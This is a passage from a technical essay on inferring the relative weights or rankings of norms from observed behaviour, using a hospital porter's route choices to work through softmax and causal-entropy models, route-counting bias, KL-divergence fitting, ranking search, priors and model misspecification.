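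The softmax gives every trip a nonzero probability, however bad the trip is. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider this important for modeling people, who often depart from the best plan. *A perturbed utility route choice model* (2021) lists the same property among the problems of standard route-choice models. The property is mostly an advantage for inferring weights, although many absurd routes can together take up a noticeable share of the probability.

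### What β and the weights measure

β always multiplies a weight in the formula, so only the products $\beta w_i$ affect the likelihood. Weights of 5 and 1 with β = 1 predict the same behavior as weights of 50 and 10 with β = 0.1. The analyst has to fix the scale by convention, either by setting one weight to 1, as here, or setting β to 1 and reporting the products.

Multiplying all the weights by ten doesn't change what a perfect minimizer does, but in the softmax with β held fixed, it makes the porter's choices much more consistent. An analyst can therefore measure the overall scale of the products $\beta w$ from those choices. But if one porter's products are all twice another's, the first may care twice as much about every norm or may just follow the norms more reliably. The analyst can still compare the ratio $w_A/w_B$ across the two porters, but comparing $\beta w_A$ alone would mix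 up how important norm A is to each porter with how reliably each follows the norms.

The value of β also depends on the unit of violation. Recording positions twice as often leaves the ratio of the weights unchanged but halves the fitted β. Readers can't tell from a β of 0.924 per wrong-side step whether the porter is reliable unless they know how long a step is.

### When chance affects the outcome

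Suppose the porter must choose between two routes. The first requires two steps on the wrong side. The second violates a rule only if a passing bed pushes the trolley into the quiet zone for one step, which has a one-in-two chance of happening. With $w = 5$, the expected violations are 2 and 2.5, so the first route is slightly better.

A softmax over whole trips can be extended to this case by multiplying each trip's exponential by the probability of its chance events, but the resulting model treats good luck as something the porter can choose. At β = 1, the safe trip scores $e^{-2} = 0.135$, the lucky version of the risky trip scores 0.5, and the unlucky version scores $0.5\,e^{-5} = 0.003$. The model predicts that the porter takes the risky route 79 percent of the time, and that the bed stays out of the way on 99 percent of those trips. Even if $w$ is raised to a million, the model still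 predicts the risky route 79 percent of the time.

Gleave and Toyer explain where this comes from. The entropy of a whole trajectory includes the randomness of the world as well as the randomness of the agent's choices, so maximizing it rewards actions with uncertain outcomes. The remedy is to maximize causal entropy, which counts only the randomness of each action given what the agent knows when taking it. The result is a softmax over the actions available in each state $x$ of the product MDP:

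$$Q(x,a) = c(x,a) + \gamma\sum_{x'} T(x,a,x')\,V(x'),$$

$$V(x) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\sum_a e^{-\beta Q(x,a)}, \qquad P(a \mid x) = e^{-\beta\,(Q(x,a)-V(x))}.$$

Here $c(x,a)$ is the expected weighted violation in the current step. The equations are those of value iteration, except that they replace the minimum over actions with a soft minimum, which approaches the true minimum as β grows. In the example, the porter now takes the risky route with probability $1/(1+e^{0.5})$, or 38 percent.

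Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia adopted this model to infer temporal-logic specifications from demonstrations, because the trajectory version in earlier work such as *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (2017) worked only in deterministic worlds or for agents who don't react to events. In their example, an agent crosses a grid while wind sometimes blows it off course. The trajectory model discounts the possibility of slipping, so it wouldn't predict that the agent corrects its path after slipping once.

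Without chance or discounting, each trip has the same probability under both kinds of softmax. The action version is still useful in this case because the analyst can compute $V$ backwards from the end of the trip and get the partition function without listing every trip.

The causal model also assumes that the demonstrator plans as if their own later choices will be random too, because $V$ is a soft minimum. An analyst who doubts this can compute the values with the ordinary minimum and apply the softmax only to the current choice. This version describes a porter who errs now but expects to behave perfectly from the next step on.

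### Counting routes

Suppose the detour on the wrong side comes in four equivalent variants, perhaps because the porter can pass either side of two pillars. All four have the same violations. A softmax over trips counts each one separately, so

$$P(\text{avoid quiet zone}) = \frac{4e^{-\beta d}}{4e^{-\beta d}+e^{-\beta w}}.$$

Fitting this to the same twenty trips leaves β at 0.924 but lowers $w$ from 4.5 to 3.0. Extra variants make the detour more probable, so a lower weight on the quiet zone is enough to explain how often the porter avoids it. In general, $n$ equivalent variants lower the apparent cost of a route by $(\ln n)/\beta$, which here is 1.386/0.924, or 1.5 steps. The distortion shrinks as the demonstrator becomes more reliable.

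The number of variants often grows with the length of the route. If the porter can take each wrong-side step in two ways, a detour of $d$ steps has $2^d$ variants with a combined score of $e^{-d(\beta - \ln 2)}$. When β is below ln 2, about 0.69, the model predicts that longer detours are more popular than shorter ones, even though they violate the norm more, and the partition function is infinite if length is unlimited.

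Bobu and colleagues tested whether people behave this way by asking participants to choose a path around an obstacle in the middle of a grid. The control version had one good path on the left and its mirror image on the right, and 47.5 percent of participants went left. Another group saw the same grid with two more equally good paths on the right. The softmax predicts that the share going left should fall to 23 percent, but it was 41 percent. Under the softmax, that share would correspond to about 1.3 paths on the right instead of three. Only 37 people took part in this version, so the figure is rough, but the difference from the softmax prediction was statistically significant.

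Switching to a softmax over actions doesn't solve the problem. Transport researchers use an equivalent model, recursive logit, in which a driver chooses one road link at a time. *Incorporating graph neural network into route choice model* (2025) explains that this model gives the same probabilities as a softmax over all possible paths. This happens because the soft minimum makes $V$ at a junction with $n$ equally good exits lower than the cost of any single exit by $(\ln n)/\beta$.

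Computing the values with the ordinary minimum removes this bonus if the variants branch off after the porter has chosen the wrong side. But if they start from four separate doors at the first junction, the softmax there counts all four, so the inferred weight would depend on how the analyst drew the map.

Transport researchers have several corrections for overlapping routes:

- Path-size logit, which *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling* (2022) calls arguably the most common route-choice model, penalizes routes that share links with others.
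- The link-size version of recursive logit does something similar using the traffic expected on each link. However, the analyst has to fix the utility parameters first, which is awkward when those parameters are what the analyst wants to infer.
- *A Recursive Logit Model with Choice Aversion* (2020) adds a penalty based on the idea that travelers dislike having many options. A penalty of $(\ln n)/\beta$ at a junction with $n$ equivalent exits would exactly cancel the bonus.

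Physical overlap isn't quite the right test for norms, though, because two corridors may share no floor space and still involve the same violations. Bobu and colleagues' own remedy, LESS, compares features instead, dividing each trip's score by a measure of how many other trips have similar features. If we use the violation counts as features and treat only exact matches as similar, the four variants together count as one route, and the fitted $w$ returns to 4.5.

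Merging trips with identical violation vectors seems a sensible default, because they rank equally under any weights. But merging is wrong for a porter who wanders through doors without thinking, because he will end up on the wrong side more often when more doors lead there.

The analyst can also list a few candidate routes instead of counting every one, but *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories* (2026) warns that the estimates can be sensitive to how the list is built. A list of the five shortest paths, which the 2022 study used, could leave out a long lawful detour. The best evidence comes from places with different numbers of variants. In a corridor with a single three-step detour, the model predicts that the porter avoids the quiet zone half the time if $w = 3.0$ and 80 percent of the time if $w = 4.5$.

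### Suspensions the analyst cannot see

In the planner's model, the demonstrator (here, the porter) decides at each step whether to keep or suspend each norm, but the analyst sees only where the porter goes. Suppose the porter goes through the quiet zone and then walks past the reporting desk. They may have suspended the reporting rule on entering the zone and so have nothing to report, or they may still owe a report and be putting it off. Walking past the desk is a lapse only in the second case, so the probability of that action depends on whether the porter suspended the rule, which the analyst can't see.

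One approach is to assume the set of suspensions that fits the record with the smallest total violation. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, do this when inferring formulas from behavior. Their algorithm tracks the smallest past violation needed to reach each automaton state, as their planner does, and at the end it picks the complete history with the smallest violation. The demonstrator keeps acting after the record ends, and the algorithm assumes that this later behavior is random. They concede that this is probably incorrect, but assuming continued compliance would make the violation look artificially small.

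The other approach is to sum the probabilities of all the hidden histories, which is the standard treatment of a hidden variable. The sum has to leave out pointless suspensions, or the route-counting problem returns with histories in place of routes. A porter on the right-hand side of the corridor could either keep norm B or suspend it for no reason, so a naive sum counts each lawful step twice, once at a reduced score. A wrong-side step has only one possible history, the one with the suspension. For two routes of equal length with $w = 5$ and β = 1, the naive sum raises the effective penalty for each wrong-side step from 1 to ln(1 + e), or 1.31. The predicted probability of avoiding the quiet zone falls from 0.881 to 0.744 when $d$ is 3, and from 0.269 to 0.053 when $d$ is 6.

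If the $m$ remaining histories that fit the record are real alternatives, their summed score is between 1 and $m$ times the score of the lowest-cost history alone. This is equivalent to a difference in cost of at most $(\ln m)/\beta$.

Hindsight is a more serious problem. If the porter never reports, the complete history with the smallest violation penalty has them suspending the rule on entry, so walking past the desk no longer looks like a lapse. An analyst who multiplies action probabilities based on this history is using later events to predict earlier ones, and the probabilities of all possible records may no longer add up to one. The interpretation at each step should use only what has happened so far. For duties such as reporting, the analyst can keep a probability for each automaton state and update it after every action. This is unnecessary for simple prohibitions such as the porter's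 two norms.

### Likelihood as a distance between policies

Some methods, INCR among them, fit weights by minimizing a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. With the right weighting, this is the same as maximizing the likelihood. Let $n(x)$ be the number of visits to state $x$, $\pi_o(a \mid x)$ the share of those visits on which the demonstrator took action $a$, and $P_w(a \mid x)$ the model's probability. Leaving out the world's transition probabilities, which don't depend on the weights, the log-likelihood is

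$$\ln L = \sum_x n(x)\sum_a \pi_o(a \mid x)\ln P_w(a \mid x) = -\sum_x n(x)\,H(\pi_o(\cdot \mid x)) - \sum_x n(x)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_o(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,P_w(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the observed choices. The entropy term depends only on the record, so the weights that minimize the visit-weighted divergence also maximize the likelihood. For the porter with $w = 5$ and β = 1, the two terms are −10.01 and −0.39, which add up to −10.40. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, give the same identity for behavioral cloning, which trains a policy to copy an expert's actions. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls this kind of fit an M-projection.

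The identity holds only if each state is weighted by its visit count. If the analyst weights all states equally, a state the porter passed through once influences the result as much as one visited a hundred times, and the result is no longer a maximum-likelihood estimate.

It also requires the divergence to run from the observed policy to the model. In that direction, the divergence is infinite if the model rules out an action the demonstrator took. A softmax gives every action some probability, so a state visited only once is enough to make the raw reverse divergence infinite, because the model allows actions the demonstrator never took there.

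Even when both divergences are finite, they can be smallest at different weights. Suppose an analyst pools the trips of two porters, one who always avoids the quiet zone and one who never does, on detours of two and six steps. Each route has half the trips in both situations. With β fixed at 2, the forward divergence is smallest at $w = 4$, halfway between the detour lengths. The reverse divergence is smallest close to $w = 2$ or $w = 6$, where the model matches the even split almost perfectly in one situation but predicts that nearly all trips take the same route in the other.

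In *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019) prefer the reverse direction for robots that learn from varied demonstrations, because the forward direction can produce a blend of behaviors that nobody demonstrated. The forward direction is the better choice for inferring priorities, because an analyst has to account for everything the demonstrators did, while a robot only has to do one sensible thing. In this example, neither direction produces a model that describes either porter, so the analyst should fit the porters separately.

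### Criteria without probabilities

An analyst can also look for weights under which the observed behavior is optimal, without modeling how people make errors. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, revive an early version of this idea. Their method requires each observed action to be at least as good as the alternatives, and maximizes the margin by which it is better, with a penalty for complicated rewards. The problem is convex, so a solver can find a global optimum. On a 16 × 16 grid with an optimal expert, the method took 1.65 seconds, and the policy it recovered matched the expert's in 94 percent of states.

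This approach fails on the porter's record, because the mixed choices are all optimal only if the two routes tie in both situations, which requires $w_A = w_B = 0$. Zhu and colleagues warn that inconsistent behavior tends to produce this trivial answer. They therefore divide the record into periods with separate rewards, which suits someone whose goals change but not someone who occasionally errs.

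A softer criterion minimizes total regret, the amount by which the chosen routes are worse than the best ones. With $w_B$ fixed at 1, the regret of the twenty trips is $2(w-3) + 2(6-w) = 6$ for every $w$ between 3 and 6, and higher outside that range. This gives the same interval as the constant error rate, and again doesn't determine where in it the ratio lies. *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization* (Junca and Leiva, 2025) offers a way to choose, with a method for suboptimal experts that favors cost functions close to a prior guess. If the hospital's handbook implied a ratio of 4, the analyst could settle on 4, but that number would come from the handbook rather than the porter.

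Kasenberg and Scheutz's 2017 paper compares the demonstrator's violations with those of an agent who acts at random, and prefers formulas for which the demonstrator does much better. This works for choosing formulas but would be a mistake for choosing weights. Over the twenty trips, the porter took ten steps in the quiet zone, the number expected from random choice, and 36 steps on the wrong side, compared with an expected 45. The porter's weighted violation minus that of random choice is therefore $0 \cdot w_A - 9w_B$. For any fixed total weight, minimizing this difference puts all the weight on norm B, which would imply that the porter doesn't care at all about avoiding the quiet zone.

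## Fitting the weights or the ordering

The analyst has to find the weights with the highest likelihood. For two norms, this is easy to do by trying every ratio between 0.1 and 100 in small steps. Ten norms require fitting nine ratios and β, and trying ten values of each would mean running the planner ten billion times. The likelihood changes smoothly with the weights, so the analyst can instead use its slope to decide which way to adjust them. The likelihood has no such slope over rankings, so fitting a ranking needs a different kind of search.

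### Matching expected and observed violations

Under the softmax over whole trips, the log-probability of a trip $\tau$ is

$$\ln P(\tau) = -\beta\sum_i w_i\, v_i(\tau) - \ln Z.$$

When $w_i$ increases, the first term changes at the rate $-\beta v_i(\tau)$. The term $-\ln Z$ changes at the rate $\beta\,\mathbb{E}[v_i]$, where $\mathbb{E}[v_i]$ is the average violation of norm $i$ that the model predicts. Adding this up over the recorded trips $\tau_1, \ldots, \tau_K$ gives

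$$\frac{\partial \ln L}{\partial w_i} = \beta \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(\mathbb{E}_k[v_i] - v_i(\tau_k)\big),$$

where $\mathbb{E}_k$ is the model's average for the situation of trip $k$. The slope is β times the difference between expected and observed violation. If the demonstrator broke a norm more than the model predicts, the weight on that norm is too high.

For the porter, the fit starts at $w = 5$ and β = 1, with the weight on norm B fixed at 1. The expected number of entries into the quiet zone is then 1.19 in the ten trips of situation 1 and 7.31 in the ten trips of situation 2, or 8.50 in total. The porter made 10, so the slope is −1.50 and $w$ must fall. Expected and observed entries are equal at $w = 4.5$, whatever β is, because 4.5 is halfway between the two detour lengths. The best β is then 0.924, which gives the softmax fit found earlier, with a log-likelihood of −10.01.

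The step size also matters. If the analyst keeps β at 1 and adds the slope to $w$ at each step, the estimate goes from 5 to 3.5, then 6.5, then 0.5, and does not converge. Dividing the slope by the curvature of the log-likelihood avoids this. The curvature is β² times the variance of the predicted number of quiet-zone entries. It is 3.02 at the starting point, so the first corrected step moves the estimate to 4.50.

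The log-likelihood of this model has a single peak when written in terms of the products $\beta w_i$, so the search cannot get stuck on a lower one. This is no longer guaranteed if the violation measure has unknown parameters of its own, such as the power to which the porter's step counts should be raised. *Gradients can train reward models* (Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain, 2025) presents a gradient method for fitting maximum-entropy models to recorded behavior that finds the global optimum without requiring rewards to be linear in their parameters. The method is unnecessary for ordinary norm weights because the reward is linear in them.

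If the porter had never entered the quiet zone, the expected number of entries would always exceed the observed zero, so $w$ would rise forever and the record would support only a lower bound. A demonstrator who breaks a norm more often than someone indifferent to it would push the weight below zero, as if they enjoyed breaking it. Kasenberg allows only weights of zero or more, so the fitted weight would be exactly zero. A weight of zero is therefore worth investigating, because something the model leaves out, such as impatience, may be leading the demonstrator to break the norm.

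### Inverse norm conflict resolution

Kasenberg and Scheutz's INCR algorithm applies the same general idea to a demonstrator in an MDP. It infers the weights of LTL norms from observed trajectories.

The first step turns the trajectories into an "observed" policy in the product MDP. Suppose the porter reaches the same corridor junction thirty times. On ten of these, they have come through the quiet zone and owe a report, and they turn toward the reporting desk nine times. On the other twenty, they turn toward it once. The product MDP has a separate state for each case, so the observed policy assigns the turn a probability of 0.9 when the porter owes a report and 0.05 when they don't. A policy based on location alone would assign it a probability of one third in both cases.

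To place each step in the product, the analyst must also decide which norms the porter had suspended. For completed trips, the interpretation with the smallest violation doesn't depend on the weights, because each norm has its own automaton and its own suspensions. An analyst who uses that interpretation can compute the observed policy once and reuse it throughout the search.

INCR then looks for the weights that minimize the relative entropy, or KL divergence, between the observed policy $\pi_o$ and the optimal policy $\pi^*_w$ that the planner returns for weights $w$:

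$$w^* = \arg\min_{w \ge 0}\; \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_o \,\|\, \pi^*_w\big).$$

According to Kasenberg, the algorithm does this with fixed-point iteration and gradient descent. The summary doesn't explain how the two fit together, but the softmax over actions suggests a natural division of labor. Fixed-point iteration computes the values under the current weights, along with the amount by which each weight affects them:

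$$D_i(x,a) = c_i(x,a) + \gamma \sum_{x'} T(x,a,x') \sum_{a'} P_w(a' \mid x')\, D_i(x',a').$$

Here $c_i(x,a)$ is the expected violation of norm $i$ in the current step, before weighting, and $D_i(x,a)$ is the total discounted violation of that norm to expect after taking action $a$ in state $x$ and then behaving as the model predicts. The gradient step then changes the weights using

$$\frac{\partial \ln L}{\partial w_i} = \beta \sum_x n(x) \sum_a \big(P_w(a \mid x) - \pi_o(a \mid x)\big)\, D_i(x,a),$$

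where $n(x)$ is the number of visits to state $x$. The new weights change the values, so the analyst repeats both steps until the weights stop moving.

This is again expected minus observed violation, but the "observed" part takes only the next action from the demonstration and uses the model's prediction for everything after it. If the porter turns away from the reporting desk, the formula counts the predicted violations that follow, even if the porter actually reported a minute later. The sum includes the later turn toward the desk as a separate choice.

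The porter's four stray trips would make the divergence from a strictly optimal policy infinite. Such a policy also changes only when $w$ crosses 3 or 6, so a small change in the weights would almost always have no effect, and gradient descent wouldn't work. INCR must therefore make the optimal policy partly random at some point, but Kasenberg doesn't specify how, or how much each state counts in the total divergence.

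There is little evidence about how well INCR works. Kasenberg mentions simulated tests of the planner and of the formula-learning algorithm but describes no test domains or results for INCR. Scheutz and Little say that their laboratory's methods had formal guarantees but give no accuracy figures.

It would be fairer to judge the recovered weights by whether they predict the right behavior in new situations than by whether they match the known weights used to generate the behavior. Even a perfect algorithm could fail to recover those weights. For example, the vacuum-cleaning robot behaves the same way around the broken glass for a wide range of injury weights. The divergence is equally small across that range, so the weight the algorithm returns depends on where its search began.

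### Intervals and priors

The porter's best-fitting ratio is 4.5, but twenty trips are too few to determine it precisely. A common way to get a 95 percent interval is to keep every value of $w$ for which the log-likelihood, after refitting β, is within 1.92 of the maximum. For the porter, this interval runs almost exactly from 3 to 6. We would infer the same range from a porter who never erred and switched routes somewhere between three and six steps.

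A Bayesian analyst instead starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the weights before seeing the record, and multiplies it by the likelihood to get a posterior, up to a normalizing constant. A prior on $\ln w$ is sensible because it can treat "A matters ten times as much as B" and "B matters ten times as much as A" symmetrically. Suppose $\ln w$ is uniformly distributed between $\ln 0.1$ and $\ln 100$. The prior probability that $w$ lies between 3 and 6 is then $\ln 2 / \ln 1000$, or about 10 percent.

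With a constant error rate of 0.2, the record is $4^6 = 4{,}096$ times as likely for a ratio inside that interval as for one outside it, because the porter makes four errors instead of ten. The posterior probability of the interval is 99.8 percent. But the analyst chose 0.2 because it fit the record best, and treating this estimate as known makes the result look much more certain than it is. If the error rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.5, averaging the likelihood over that range lowers the factor from 4,096 to 76 and the posterior probability to 89 percent.

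A prior also gives a finite answer when the likelihood alone would not. If the porter had avoided the quiet zone on all twenty trips, the posterior would put nearly all its probability on ratios above 6. Its median would be about 24 if the prior capped the ratio at 100, but about 245 if the cap were 10,000. The record is the same in both cases, so the analyst should report the lower bound and not the median.

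With more than a few weights, the analyst can't evaluate the posterior everywhere and has to sample from it. A Metropolis sampler proposes a small random change to the weights and accepts it if the posterior goes up. Otherwise, it accepts the change with a probability equal to the ratio of the new posterior to the old. The weights it visits over a long run form a sample from the posterior.

Keeping a distribution over weights also helps an analyst decide what to observe next. Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022) do this in MORAL, a method that combines diverse demonstrations of social norms and tunes an agent interactively to someone's preferences. They tested it on a delivery task and an emergency task with conflicting norms. MORAL applies weights to rewards learned from demonstrations rather than to measured violations of formulas, but its approach to weights can be used for violations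 too. If the porter's ratio is probably between 3 and 6, trips with a detour of four or five steps would narrow that range, while trips with a detour of twelve would add very little.

### Searching over rankings

There are $n!$ strict rankings of $n$ norms, so the porter's two norms can be ranked in only two ways. Each ranking is wrong on ten of the twenty trips. With a constant error rate, the best-fitting rate for either ranking is therefore one half, which is equivalent to predicting at random, and the log-likelihood is −13.86.

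Akaike's information criterion (AIC) compares models with different numbers of parameters. It is twice the number of fitted parameters minus twice the log-likelihood, so lower is better. The ranking has one fitted parameter (the error rate) and an AIC of 29.7. The weighted model has two parameters and an AIC of 24.0, whether its errors follow the softmax or a constant rate.

The porter's shift could still be luck. If the length of the detour made no difference and the porter avoided the quiet zone on ten trips out of twenty, a split between the two situations at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about 2.3 percent of the time, so the shift is fairly strong evidence against a strict ranking with a constant error rate. A ranking whose error rate rises with the length of the detour would fit as well as weights do, but the analyst would then be calling a trade-off an error.

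As the number of norms grows, checking every ranking becomes impractical. Five norms have 120 rankings, ten have 3.6 million, and 19 have about $1.2 \times 10^{17}$. If each observation is a choice between two known routes, an exact method can find the best ranking without checking them all. The highest-ranked norm on which the routes differ decides the choice, so the choices left undecided by the top few norms depend only on which norms those are, not on their order. The analyst can therefore build the best ranking of each set of norms from the best rankings of its subsets with one norm fewer. For 19 norms, this takes about 5 million steps.

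A greedy search is simpler, and it also works when the analyst has to rerun the planner for every ranking. Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) use one in *ScenicRules* to adjust the priorities among 19 driving rules. They count more than $10^{35}$ possible orderings, including partial ones, so they sort the rules into groups and rank the groups. Their algorithm tries swapping each pair of groups, keeps the swap that most improves agreement with the data, and repeats until no swap helps.

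The data are human judgments about which of two trajectories is better in 92 traffic scenarios, rather than records of how people drove. The algorithm therefore needs no planner and no model of the demonstrator's errors. However, someone asked which route the porter should take may choose a different route from the one a porter in a hurry would take. The same search would work on demonstrations if the analyst replaced the agreement rate with the likelihood.

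The default order agreed with 80.9 percent of the judgments. Using greedy search to fit a separate order to each scenario raised this to 85.97 percent, the same as the best result from checking every order, and the search finished after two rounds. When the algorithm could swap only neighboring groups, it reached 85.08 percent. This is a weak test of greedy search because Chang and colleagues left out two groups and kept the safety-critical group on top, so only four groups could move. Four groups have 24 possible orders, and two rounds of swaps already check 12 of them. The agreement rate also appears to be measured on the same judgments used to choose the orders, so part of the improvement may be chance.

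Greedy search can fail with as few as three norms. Suppose the analyst has data on fifteen choices, and in each one two of the porter's norms conflict. Norm C forbids bumping into patients.

| Conflict | Choices that protect the first norm | Choices that protect the second norm |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 3 | 2 |
| A against C | 1 | 4 |
| B against C | 4 | 1 |

The ranking A, B, C explains eight of the fifteen choices. Swapping any two norms lowers that to seven or five, so a search that only swaps norms stops there, even though the ranking B, C, A explains ten. The analyst could find that ranking by letting the search move one norm to any position, or by starting it from several different rankings.

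A Metropolis sampler can also escape a local optimum, because it sometimes accepts a worse ranking. With an error rate of 0.2, it accepts a proposed move from A, B, C to B, A, C one time in four, and a second swap then leads to the best ranking, B, C, A. Sampling also measures uncertainty. If all six rankings are equally likely beforehand, B, C, A has a posterior probability of 86 percent, and the probability that B outranks C is 93 percent. With many norms, often no single ranking is probable, but a few pairwise priorities are nearly certain.

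Reordering the norms can also improve the fit by compensating for a badly written norm. In one scenario of Chang and colleagues, several pedestrians come close to the car. The default order favors an evasive maneuver to keep more distance, but most people preferred the car to hold its course. The search therefore ranked predictable driving above the group of rules that includes clearance. Chang and colleagues suggest instead that people judged the car less harshly because the pedestrians had caused the clearance violation. If so, it would be better to rewrite the clearance rule to cover only violations the driver causes than to change the order.

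### The cost of replanning

A new set of weights can change the optimal behavior, so each step of a search can require another run of the planner. Estimating slopes by changing one weight at a time takes $n + 1$ runs per step for $n$ norms. The recursion for $D_i$ needs only one run per step, plus a simpler calculation for each norm that doesn't search for the best actions again.

Starting each run from the previous values saves more time. With γ at 0.99, value iteration takes about 690 sweeps through the states to shrink its error a thousandfold. If the old values are already within 1 percent of the new ones because the weights have changed little, about 230 sweeps give the same accuracy. The analyst can also reuse old policies. A fixed policy's expected violations of each norm don't depend on the weights, so computing its weighted total under new weights takes one multiplication per norm.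 Without any further planning, this total gives an upper limit on the lowest possible weighted violation.

These savings don't stop the number of product states from growing. In their 2020 work on explanations, Kasenberg and colleagues called their temporal-logic planner impractical for nontrivial domains, and an inverse method has to run such a planner many times.

Reported running times are not always a good guide to how hard the problem is. Scheutz and Little found that a maximum-entropy learner took about 50 hours to infer a reward function for fetching a basket in a simulated supermarket with 437 states. The inferred reward was close to the true one, but they concluded that the approach is infeasible except on similarly simple tasks. With so few states, one sweep of value iteration takes only a few thousand updates, so the 50 hours probably reflect the implementation more than the problem.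 But the task involved no norms with memory, and adding ten norms with two-state automata would increase the number of states to about 447,000.

### Learning the norms along with the weights

If the list of norms may be incomplete, the analyst has to infer the norms as well. Software that finds patterns in records of program behavior can supply candidates. Kasenberg and Scheutz's 2017 paper describes one such tool, Texada. The user gives it a template, and it returns the matching formulas that the records satisfy to within chosen thresholds of support and confidence. Norm conflicts make this difficult. The porter obeyed norm A on ten of the twenty trips and norm B on the other ten, so a search for rules that hold on 90 percent of trips would find neither.

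The algorithm in the 2017 paper tolerates violations because it scores formulas by comparing the demonstrator with a random agent. It also favors short formulas, so it returns a set of Pareto-efficient ones, for which it found no alternative that does better on one criterion without doing worse on the other. The analyst then picks one formula from the set. In 2018, Kasenberg proposed combining this algorithm with INCR in future work to learn several norms and their weights together. Scheutz and Little describe the 2017 work more generously, as a way to find a minimal set of norms that reproduces the observed behavior once the best weights for those norms are inferred.

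Deane and Ray's *Symplex* learns whole hierarchies of norms as logical constraints by combining imitation of an expert with the agent's own exploration. The constraints are defeasible, meaning exceptions can override them, so the agent can adapt when it encounters new behavior. The exploration adds little for an analyst of human behavior, because the agent's own trials show only what its actions lead to, not what the expert cares about.

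The analyst may also know the norms but not their exact limits, such as how much distance is enough. Chang and colleagues tune these limits one rule at a time, starting with the highest-ranked rules because those decide the most comparisons. Agreement with human judgments rose from 80.9 to 81.8 percent, a gain smaller than the variation of about two points between splits of the data.

They also tried different definitions of the same rules. In one variant, the direction the car was facing, rather than the path it would take, determined which vehicles counted as being in front. Agreement changed only from 80.97 to 81.63 percent, and only 23 of the rulebook's preferences were different, but the deciding rule changed in 251 cases. Two sets of norms can therefore lead to nearly the same predictions for different reasons.

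An analyst can learn norms and weights together by fitting weights for a long list of candidate norms, with a penalty on the sum of the weights. The penalty removes norms that don't improve the fit enough by setting their weights to zero. It is only meaningful if the analyst fixes β and puts the violations on comparable scales. If β were free, the fit could shrink every weight and raise β to compensate.

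The penalty can't replace missing evidence, though. Suppose the analyst adds a norm against crossing the center line to the porter's list, and every detour involves one crossing. If a wrong-side step has a weight of 1, the twenty trips show only that a quiet-zone step weighs about 4.5 more than a crossing. Weights of 4.5 and 0 fit exactly as well as 10 and 5.5. The first pair has the lower penalty because its total is smaller. Leaving out the new norm also gives a better AIC, since the extra parameter raises it from 24.0 to 26.0. But a porter who cares about crossings would have produced the same record. To distinguish the two pairs, the analyst would need trips on which the direct route takes two steps in the quiet zone. The porter would switch to the quiet zone when the detour exceeds 9 steps with the first pair of weights, and 14.5 with the second.

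## Checking whether demonstrators behave as the model assumes

The softmax with a ratio of 4.5 and β = 0.924 exactly reproduces the two proportions in the record of the porter's twenty trips, but this is weak evidence for the model because it has two free parameters. A porter who was short of time or had missed a sign could have left the same record. Before trusting the ratio, the analyst needs to know how each of these alternatives would distort it and where in the data each would show.

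### Costs that are not violations

Suppose each wrong-side step also takes extra time, and the porter minds this. If $c$ is the importance of the time lost per step, the porter avoids the quiet zone when $w_A > d\,(w_B + c)$. The ratio fitted to the record, 4.5, is then $w_A/(w_B + c)$. If the lost time matters as much as the wrong-side violation itself, $c$ equals $w_B$ and the true ratio of $w_A$ to $w_B$ is 9. If the quiet zone were instead the slower route, perhaps because of its heavy doors, the fitted ratio would be too high.

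The twenty trips can't show the effect of lost time separately, because lost time rises in proportion to the number of wrong-side steps. Other trips could, such as those that offer two lawful routes of different lengths, where a porter who cares only about violations has no reason to prefer the shorter one. Trips through a corridor where the wrong side is no slower would also help, because there a porter with a true ratio of 9 would accept up to nine wrong-side steps. Once the records include such trips, the analyst can add time to the violation vector and give it its own weight.

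### Missing norms

Suppose the porter has a ratio of 6 and a β of 2, and considers breaking the unwritten chapel rule as bad as taking three wrong-side steps. If every detour passes the chapel, the porter switches to the quiet zone at three wrong-side steps instead of six. An analyst who doesn't know about the chapel rule infers the correct β of 2 but a ratio of 3, half the true value, and the fit shows no sign of the error.

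If only half the detours pass the chapel, the porter avoids the quiet zone on 75 percent of trips when $d$ is 3 and on 25 percent when $d$ is 6. The analyst now infers a ratio of 4.5 and a β of 0.73. The ratio is still too low, and the missing norm now also makes a reliable porter look unreliable. The analyst could find the cause by sorting the trips by whether the detour passes the chapel. When $d$ is 3, the porter takes nearly every detour that doesn't pass it and half of those that do.

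*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) uses a low fitted β as a warning sign. In its example, a robot arm moves a cup from a shelf to a table and has to infer from a demonstration how much the person cares about efficiency, keeping the cup close to the table, and keeping it away from a laptop. After a noisy human demonstration of keeping the cup close to the table, the method still found the right weights, with a moderately high β. The next demonstration perfectly showed keeping the cup away from the person's body, which wasn't one of the three features, and the method assigned almost equal probability to all the weights, at the lowest values of β.

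Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the warning can fail when the known features happen to explain the behavior fairly well. This happens with the porter whose every detour passes the chapel. So although a low β is a reason to look for a missing norm, a norm may be missing even when β is high.

This use of β fits how economists interpret the softmax. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains that economists attribute the randomness to factors that the person sees and the analyst doesn't. Each choice is then optimal from the person's point of view, and β measures how much the analyst is missing. But the formula assumes that the unseen factors are drawn afresh at every choice, which isn't true of a fixed feature such as a chapel.

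### Mistaken beliefs and lack of skill

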